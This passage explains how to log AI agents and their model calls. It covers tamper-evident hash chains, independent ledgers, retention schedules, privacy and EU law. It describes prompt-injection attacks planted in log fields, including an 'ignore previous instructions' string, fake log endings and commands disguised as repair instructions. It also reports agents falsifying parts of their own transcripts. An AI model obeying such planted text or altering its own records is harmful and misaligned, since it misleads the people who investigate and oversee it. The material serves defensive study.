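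The proof grows slowly with the size of the log. According to the documentation of Quipu-Log, a logging program, the proof for a log of a million entries needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) notes that Certificate Transparency, the public system for recording website certificates, uses this method for billions of certificates. That system can also prove that a newer version of a log still contains everything in an older one.

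### Whether it is worth protecting an incomplete log

Hashes and signatures may protect a log that was incomplete from the start. An example illustrates Zhao's proof of this limitation. On Monday, an agent sends three approved emails and logs all three. On Tuesday, it does the same but also sends a fourth, unapproved email that it doesn't log. The two logs are identical except for the times, and both pass every hash and signature check, so no test that uses only the agent's log can show that Tuesday was different.

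The objection is right about the limits of a hash chain, and Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system. But an intruder who breaks in on Friday still can't rewrite Tuesday's entries without being noticed, as long as a witness has Tuesday's hash. Entries the intruder writes after taking control may be false, but the older ones are still good evidence.

A hash chain adds so little overhead that a deployer rarely has to choose between using one and logging more of the agent's actions. The greater danger is that buyers will assume a tamper-evident log is complete. A buyer should ask the seller which records of the agent's actions are made outside the agent's own software.

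### A second record

The software that carries out an agent's actions usually also writes the log of them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, had language models examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting that software.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the 2026 OpenAI incident had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. An agent's transcript therefore can't always be trusted and needs an independent record alongside it.

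Dai and colleagues tested both kinds of protection. They added a hash chain to a programming agent's software, then made the software write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed its own check in all 28 runs. The researchers also kept a ledger outside the agent's software that recorded every exchange with the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. They compared the ledger with the log, looking for events missing from the log and for log entries with no matching event, and found all 28 false logs.

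A harder test used 84 new runs and rules fixed in advance. The comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs. It also revealed a real fault in SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This left gaps in the logs of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs, and nothing in those logs showed that entries were missing.

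Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record to detect alterations. Dai and colleagues altered 115 logs in one place each. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. A majority vote of human readers identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

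The second record can also miss falsified results. In another 14 runs, the researchers made the agent's software report failed tests as passed, both in its log and to the model, so the ledger of exchanges with the model contained the same false results. But the ledger also held each test program's exit code, which revealed the false reports in all 11 runs where a test had failed. An independent record should therefore cover the agent's actions as well as its exchanges with the model.

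An operator who controls both records can falsify both, but the provider's copy, if it still exists, can serve as a third record. In the 84 runs, the provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly.

The mail server's log can serve as the second record for the invoicing agent, as long as the agent has its own account. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway lists one more email than the agent's log, but employees share the agent's account, so nobody can tell who sent the extra email.

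Approvals need independent records as well. In the same example, the agent's chat window records that an employee clicked to confirm an email, but the company's authorisation server has no matching approval. Zhao counts this as a breach of the company's policy, which requires the server to record an approval for that recipient and that exact file. One unapproved email disproves the claim that "a person approves every external email", but proving it requires a complete record of emails from a system that no email can bypass.

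### HANSARD

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design for groups of agents. It assumes that the agents may try to mislead a later investigation and that part of the logging system may help them do so.

HANSARD records five kinds of event: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes, and task handoffs between agents. The recorders are separate from the agents and keep their signing keys in protected hardware. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a jump from entry 41 to entry 43 immediately triggers an alarm. However, an action that bypasses all five recording points leaves no gap in the numbers, so it doesn't trigger this alarm.

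Before the agents start work, the deployer signs and publishes a readiness profile. It states which channels the system records, which known channels it doesn't, and how long the deployer will keep the records. Investigators can then distinguish evidence the deployer never collected from evidence that has gone missing.

The design lets investigators claim only what their evidence supports, and the evidence available to them depends on how well the deployer prepared.

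| Evidence tier | Evidence | Permitted claim | Readiness level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible account based on ordinary logs | A hypothesis only | L0: no protected recording |
| E1 | A protected record from one recorder, with proof that it is unaltered and has no gaps | What the record contains, and advice on repairs | L1: a list of recorded channels, saved data for replays, and fixed alarm thresholds |
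| E2 | E1, plus replays that test whether the harm still happens without the suspected cause | What caused the harm | L1 |
| E3 | E2, plus independent recorders under separate control | Which person or organisation the agents acted for | L2: L1, plus standing arrangements between the organisations involved |

Work done after an incident cannot raise the readiness level. If the invoicing company had only its agent's ordinary log, even a full trace would count as E0. This limit is too strict for the first response, since the trace is ample reason to block the outside address. The limit makes more sense when the company is deciding whether to accuse the supplier.

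The replays address a problem that a simple log search can miss. If two agents are each told to send the same file, removing either one leaves the other to send it, so testing them one at a time would clear both. HANSARD also tests what happens when investigators remove all the agents together.

Sardianos and colleagues have not tested the design in use and call it "an architecture, not a system". They don't know whether it would be affordable at normal volumes of work. If a hosted model changes without notice, replays may be impossible, in which case investigators could not reach E2. The experiments by Dai and colleagues support recording outside the agent's software, but they provide no evidence on whether the tiers or the replays would work.

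### Log entries as untrusted input

Even a complete and unaltered log can contain an attack. Security software records text that outsiders send, such as web addresses, attempted usernames and browser user-agent strings. If a model later reads the log, any of that text can carry a prompt injection.

Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how an attacker could put instructions in the browser name of a web request, which the victim's system then logged. When the victim asked Google's assistant about recent activity, the assistant read the instructions and could show a link to a fraudulent website. Google reported the problem fixed in March 2025, after it stopped the assistant's log summaries from displaying clickable links. Planted text could still distort a summary.

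Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured such distortion in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, using synthetic security logs and GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. Each figure in the table is the share of 120 attacks that the planted text hid or played down.

| Planted text | Model's task | No defence | Fields labelled as untrusted | Labels and a fixed choice of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore previous instructions" | Classify the entry | 0% | 0% | 0% |
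| A false note from a security administrator | Classify the entry | 68% | 15% | 33% |
| A fake end to the log, followed by a harmless verdict | Summarise the entry | 96% | 75% | 38% |

A company that tested only the first attack would wrongly conclude that its system was safe. The defences helped, but none stopped the other two attacks. The second attack was more successful when the answers were restricted than when only labels were used.

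The danger is greater when the model can also act. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted 32 commands in cloud logs, disguised, for example, as repair instructions, and tested each command five times on each of eight models. The models could issue commands to investigate and fix problems, but the test software intercepted these before they ran. Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command in 86.2% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Telling the models not to carry out repairs cut the rate to 30% for Llama and below 2% for the rest. Newer models may do better, but the results varied so widely that deployers should test the model they use.

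Filters gave little protection. Microsoft's filter detected one of the 32 planted commands and Google's detected none, though both detected the same text without the surrounding log format.

Because attackers can plant text in logs, a model that reads them should have no tools that can change anything, or should need a person's approval to use them. The attack logs that Hugging Face analysed with a model, for example, contained commands that the attacking agents had written. The software should mark text from outsiders, as with tool results, and the model should cite the log entries behind each conclusion so that staff can check them. It is also safer to let the model add alerts but not dismiss those raised by fixed rules, so that planted text can't remove those alerts, though it may still waste the staff's time.

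## Limits on what may be logged, kept and read

Recording more would narrow most of the gaps in a deployment's logs. An organisation might therefore decide to store every prompt, document and action in full and never delete anything. This policy depends on four claims:

1. More data improves detection.
2. The organisation can afford to store it.
3. It can control who reads it.
4. The people whose words it stores accept this.

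### More data and better detection

Some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of success, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 500 will succeed. A filter that checks each request separately can't connect the attempts, but software that compares a month of requests can find 500 near-copies.

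Staff can't detect an attack from data that nobody examines, as with the agents' reasoning that OpenAI saved during the attack on Hugging Face. But stored data is still useful after someone else raises the alarm, because staff can use it to find out what the attacker did and whom to warn.

Both uses justify keeping data for a while, but not keeping everything forever. Software needs only a fingerprint of each prompt to find near-copies. A fingerprint is a short code that, unlike a hash, stays similar when the text is similar. An adversary can also wait out any fixed retention period, an option that Sardianos and colleagues list. If an attacker spreads 500 attempts evenly over a year, a log kept for 30 days holds only about 41 of them at a time.

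### What storage costs

Dynatrace's *The State of Log Management in 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 450 senior IT leaders at companies with annual revenues of at least $750 million. Half the organisations drop or never collect an average of 86% of their logs because of cost, even after filtering and aggregating them. Average spending on logs was nearly $2.5 million a year, and 67% said the cost of their current approach outweighs its value. Respondents attributed an average 93% rise in log volume over the past year to AI.

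Dynatrace sells the kind of log-management platform that the report recommends. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey, but the figures are respondents' estimates. A press release about the survey (Dynatrace, 2026) lists the 86% in one bullet point without mentioning that it applies to only half of the organisations.

The average doesn't show how much evidence the companies lost, since dropping a million entries that record a healthy server would hardly affect an investigation. The loss also depends on how the software chooses which entries to drop. If it keeps a random 14% of entries, all five entries of a five-step trace survive about once in 18,600 traces. Keeping a random 14% of whole traces costs the same and preserves a complete record of 14% of attacks.

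Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* notes that the people who delete logs often work in platform or cost-control teams and are responsible for spending, while the security team discovers that the logs are gone during an incident. A security team should therefore have to approve any cut to the logs it relies on.

The text of ordinary chats is cheap to store. If a request uses 3,100 tokens, as in the insurance example, and each token takes about 4 bytes, a million requests take up about 12 gigabytes. Loading that text into a searchable log costs about $31, at an assumed price of $2.50 per gigabyte.

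Agents produce far more text because their software usually sends the whole context again at every step. If an agent takes 50 steps and its context grows steadily to 100,000 tokens, the model receives about 2.5 million tokens, or 10 megabytes. A million such tasks would cost about $25,000 to load. The deployer can avoid most of this by storing each new piece of text once and saving an ordered list of the pieces in each context. This cuts the volume to about 400 kilobytes per task and the cost to about $1,000 per million tasks.

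These figures leave out searching, backups and staff time, but they suggest that cost is a poor reason for keeping no record of an agent's payments and a better one for dropping routine server data.

### What is left after 30 days

Many logging services delete entries after a fixed time unless the customer chooses otherwise. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* warns that its log workspace keeps data for 30 days by default. With that setting, a company could not use the workspace to reconstruct an agent's activity from three months ago. It recommends keeping security data searchable for 90 to 180 days. Companies can keep data for up to 12 years in total by using cheaper storage that is slower to search.

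Providers usually delete their copy of a conversation on a similar schedule, such as OpenAI's default of up to 30 days. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. However, it keeps text for up to two years if its classifiers flag it as violating the company's rules, and keeps the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. Google keeps prompts, context and outputs from its Gemini API for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*.

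"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so the provider may delete the text sooner. Deployers also can't count on being able to search the provider's logs.

Discovery often takes longer than 30 days, although estimates differ widely. *M-Trends 2025*, from the Google-owned security company Mandiant, reports that the median intrusion Mandiant investigated in 2024 had lasted 11 days before detection. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* gives an average of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. IBM's figure is higher partly because it includes containment, and because a few very long cases raise an average much more than a median. Neither figure is specific to AI systems. Among the AI incidents of 2026, Anthropic found its earliest break-in after about three months, and Services Australia learned of the access to its files after 84 days.

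The table shows which copies of a conversation would survive these delays.

| Copy | After 11 days | After 84 days | After 241 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's abuse log, default | Probably | Normally not | Normally not |
| Anthropic's API copy, default | Probably | Only if flagged | Only if flagged |
| Google's Gemini API copy | Yes | Normally not | Normally not |
| Deployer's log at Microsoft, default | Yes | No | No |
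| Deployer's log, searchable for 180 days | Yes | Yes | Only with long-term storage |

After three months, the deployer is usually the only party that might still have the evidence, and it may be wrong about what it has. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, the incident responder Brandy Wityak describes asking companies for logs and hearing three days later that they couldn't find them or had never stored them. She says the first records to disappear are usually firewall logs of connections to AI services, which are often the clearest evidence of what an employee sent to an unapproved chatbot.

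### Zero-retention contracts

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider deletes the customer's prompts and responses once it has processed them. This removes one copy that someone could steal, read or demand in court. It also leaves the deployer's log, if there is one, as the only full record.

OpenAI must approve each customer for zero data retention, and some features keep data even under the contract, such as stored conversations and uploaded files, which stay until the customer deletes them. Text that the model sends to an outside tool server falls under that server's own rules. OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, with written notice. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* explains that customers must take specific steps to get zero retention in several areas, including the logging of prompts for abuse monitoring.

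In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for them on every platform where they are offered. Google Cloud, for instance, requires customers who use Claude Fable 5 to let Google share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic as predicting that customers would dislike the rule and arguing that it needed the data to detect attacks spread over several requests.

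Customers have objected to data retention, which counts against the claim that people accept being logged. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many companies in regulated industries found it hard to use models that required it. A company may have to notify its own customers and change contracts before another vendor can store their data. Strict rules also limit who may see some information, such as privileged legal material.

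Both providers responded by proposing to leave the text with the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related conversations while the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive only each alert's category and severity. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards let the customer keep the data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of that data and sends alerts to the customer, whose staff can review them. In November 2026, Anthropic was still phasing in the safeguards and offering some customers temporary zero retention for its Fable models.

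| Arrangement | Who holds the text | What the provider's staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| Default logging | The provider, plus the deployer if it logs | Text, within the provider's access rules |
| Zero retention | Only the deployer, if it logs | Results of checks on each request; text only in exceptions |
| Private Safety Processing with zero retention | The deployer | Category and severity of alerts |
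| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with customer storage | The deployer | No human review of the text required |

The new arrangements work well when the customer is the victim of an attack. If a thief uses the insurer's stolen key, the insurer wants to know and has the text it needs to investigate. The arrangements are weaker if the customer is the attacker, or if an intruder controls the customer's cloud account, because the suspect then holds the evidence. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reached a similar conclusion about 20 ways of governing deployed models. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari judged these ready only where the deployer cooperates and the user has low to moderate abilities.

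Consent also has to come from the people who write the messages, not only the company that signs the contract. For a bank, that includes employees and customers. If employees think a manager will read every question, some will probably turn to unapproved AI tools.

### Stored chats as a target

Stored chats attract thieves because people tell chatbots things they would not put in an ordinary form. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, had left a database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log lines, including chats in plain text and secret keys, and anyone who found it could have run commands on it. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. The discovery doesn't show that anyone else had copied the data.

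The fault was in the storage, so no safeguard on the model would have helped. A similar mistake affected Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' questions to other companies' models. 404 Media reported in early 2026 that a researcher had gained access to about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Chats can also leak without a database fault. In August 2025, Forbes found that search engines had listed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok, because pressing the "share" button created a public web page.

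Access rules reduce part of this risk. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations the company keeps for its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in specified cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it. Each access creates an entry in a log that the reviewers can't change. Rules like these mainly deter staff from misusing their access, and would not help if someone left the database open. Encrypting the database and storing the keys on another system would protect a stolen copy, unless the thief also obtained the keys.

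Restricted access also slows legitimate work. In 2025, for example, privacy controls kept Anthropic's engineers from examining bad answers. A deployer can prepare an emergency procedure in which a second person approves the request, access ends after an hour, and the system records every conversation opened.

Deletion is the only protection that works against every kind of leak. If a service handles 10,000 chats a day, a thief who copies the whole store gets 300,000 chats if the service deletes them after 30 days, and 7.3 million if it deletes them after two years. It is therefore much safer for an organisation to claim that it can control access to a small, recent store than to a large, old one.

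### Minimisation and redaction

Data minimisation requires an organisation to handle only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. For a log, this means deciding which security check each field is needed for. To check for misdirected refunds, the insurer needs to know whether the money went to the account on file, so the log can record "match" or "no match" instead of the account number.

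Redaction programs replace personal details, such as names, addresses and account numbers, with labels before the text is stored. Recall is the share of personal details that a program finds, and precision is the share of its replacements that were actually personal details. OpenAI (2025) claims "state-of-the-art precision" for its Privacy Filter, but recall is more important for privacy because missed details stay in the log. If a million messages contain 200,000 personal details and a filter finds 98% of them, 4,000 remain.

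Removing every name from a text doesn't make it anonymous. "I'm the only vet in my village and I've just lost my licence" contains no name, but the neighbours would know who wrote it.

Correct redaction can also destroy evidence. In the invoicing incident, the most useful fact was the outside email address, which a redaction program would correctly treat as personal data. The software could instead replace each address with a code that stays the same throughout the log. An investigator could then see that the address in the supplier's email is the one that received the file, and ask for the real address only if they need it.

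A plain hash is a poor choice for this code because one graphics card can hash all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers in seconds and compare the results with the log. The software should compute the code with a secret key and store the key separately from the log. Anyone with the key can still connect the codes to people, so the law generally still treats the log as personal data.

### Reading conversations in groups

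Staff often want to know what kinds of misuse are happening without reading anyone's chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described a method for this in *Clio* (2024):

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic, leaving out private details.
2. Software turns the descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones.
3. A model gives each group a title and a summary, again without private details.
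4. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations.
5. Another model checks the remaining summaries for private information.

Analysts using Clio see groups of conversations rather than the conversations themselves. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is a good result for an overview, but the test didn't measure how well Clio finds attacks. Real conversations may also be harder to sort than artificial ones.

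Clio helped with coordinated misuse by revealing a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, even though no single conversation looked like a violation. It is much less suitable for finding a lone attacker, because the rule that discards small groups to protect people with unusual problems also hides unusual attacks.

Anthropic has since used Clio to study how people use Claude at work. Clio protects privacy with a series of sensible filters, but they offer no mathematical guarantee. In *Urania* (2025), Liu, Cohen and colleagues designed an alternative based on differential privacy, which adds controlled randomness to limit how much any one person's conversation can affect the published result. A stricter limit makes the summaries less detailed.

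*Cliopatra* (2026) showed how an attacker can exploit the lack of a guarantee. The attacker adds carefully written chats to the system so that it groups a target's chat with them and includes private details in the summary. Knowing only the target's basic demographics and one symptom, the attacker recovered the target's medical history in 39% of cases. The test used artificial chats, and the attack requires access to the summaries. A deployer that keeps summaries within a small team is at less risk than one that publishes them, but it should still treat them as confidential.

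### Logging duties in the EU

The EU AI Act requires some logging, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. An agent that answers questions about home insurance would normally not count as high-risk.

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people to identify risks and substantial changes, and to monitor the system in use.
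- Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep those logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.
- Article 26(6) places the same minimum on the deployer for the logs that it controls.

The Act uses "provider" for the company that builds the high-risk system, even if another company trained the model inside it. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through an example with a bank, a recruitment tool built around another company's model. The builder of the tool is responsible for its final compliance but depends on the model's developer for some of the technical information. The builder must still keep its own logs even if it has a zero-retention contract with that developer.

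These duties were due to apply to listed uses, such as recruitment, from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Sardianos and colleagues consider six months short compared with how long intrusions stay hidden and lawsuits take. IBM's average of 241 days supports them, although it includes some days after discovery. A deployer that deletes all its logs as soon as the Act permits could have no evidence of when a breach began.

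The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary and generally forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. It also gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. The conflict with the EU AI Act's logging requirements is limited for three reasons. Article 12 of the AI Act requires logging of events, which need not include the full text of every conversation. Articles 19 and 26(6) allow other laws, particularly data-protection law, to set a different retention period for logs. And a company can refuse to erase data that the law requires it to keep, or that it needs for legal claims.

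Security is also a recognised reason for handling personal data under the GDPR, as long as the handling is strictly necessary and proportionate. That supports keeping a suspicious conversation during an investigation, but not keeping everyone's conversations for ten years in case one is needed later.

Wityak says that regulators judge companies by whether their measures were appropriate to the risk, and that companies can defend their decisions more easily if they have documented them. But she has also seen a company harmed because it recorded that a control was necessary and then did not introduce it. She advises companies that postpone a control to write down why, what protects them in the meantime and when they will reconsider it. The same advice applies to retention periods.

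### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

A court can override a company's deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and later argued that deleted chats might contain evidence, such as answers that reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

The order covered users of ChatGPT's free and most paid versions, and API customers except those with zero retention. It included chats that people had deleted. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI objected that the order forced the company to break its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein let it stand in June.

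OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, and the court confirmed this in October. OpenAI could then return to its normal deletion schedule, but it still had to keep the data it had already saved under the order and keep preserving data from accounts the Times had identified.

OpenAI still faced demands for chats after the order ended. In November 2025, Wang required it to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld this in January 2026. The sample could still contain private information, since removing names doesn't make a text anonymous.

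The case gives deployers a reason to decide early what not to store. An order to preserve logs could stop a company from deleting users' text on day 30, so the company can't guarantee that deletion. Such an order would have much less effect on text that the company had promised never to record.

### A tiered schedule

A deployer can keep the most private records for the shortest time. This is an invented schedule for the insurer's chat agent, and national law may require different periods.

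| Record | Ordinary period | Who can read it | Reason for the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text of contexts, answers and tool results | 6 weeks | Two named investigators, each needing the other's approval | Covers most of the time in which staff expect to notice an attack or complaint |
| Metadata, including versions, document identifiers, filter verdicts, and the amount and recipient code of each refund | 12 months | Security team | Covers IBM's average of 241 days |
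| Hashes of entries | 7 years | Security team and auditors | Allows later checks of any surviving copy |
| Records under a hold | Until the case closes, with a review every 3 months | People working on the case | Preserves evidence without keeping everything |

Hashes take little storage, and Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping them for years after the text is gone. But someone who has the hash of a short message can guess the message and hash the guess to see if it matches. To prevent this, the software should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and store that number with the text. After it deletes both, the hash reveals practically nothing about the message. If a customer has kept a copy of the entry and its random number, the insurer can still use the hash to check whether the copy is genuine.

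Copying Anthropic's longer retention period for flagged text would be risky for the insurer. Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts from the insurer's detector are real attacks, so the insurer would keep about 10,000 harmless prompts for two years. A person should confirm an alert before the text moves to a longer period. If staff can't check an alert within six weeks, they can place a hold on it.

A hold suspends deletion when someone suspects an incident. Its scope should match the suspected incident. For the false bulletin, it would cover every trace that contains one of the bulletin's passages, along with the affected memory entries and cached answers. The on-call engineer should be able to start a hold at once, because a nightly deletion program might run before a lawyer could approve one. Only the legal team should be able to end it.

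On the same day, the engineer should also ask the provider to preserve its copy. If an attack happens on 1 September and an alert arrives on 25 September, a provider that deletes text after 30 days will delete the text from the attack less than a week after the alert. The insurer's contract should name a contact for such requests and state how quickly the provider will respond. Under zero retention the provider has no copy to preserve, so the hold on the insurer's own log becomes more urgent.

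If an incident stayed hidden for 84 days, the insurer would still know which refunds the agent issued and which documents and versions it used. But the customer's exact words would have been deleted under the schedule, and an investigator might not be able to tell a jailbreak from an honest misunderstanding. The insurer accepts this loss to avoid holding months of its customers' private conversations.

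The insurer can keep the full text of security tests that use invented customers for a year or more, since a leak would expose no real customer. Anthropic's review of old test runs worked only because it had saved them. A six-week limit would have erased the record of the earliest break-in before anyone looked.

The insurer should encrypt each day's text with a separate key and destroy that key after six weeks, because copies of the text may survive in backups that are hard to edit. If it places a hold on any records, it should re-encrypt them with a new key before destroying the old one. Every three months, staff should check that they can retrieve an eleven-month-old metadata entry but not a seven-week-old conversation.
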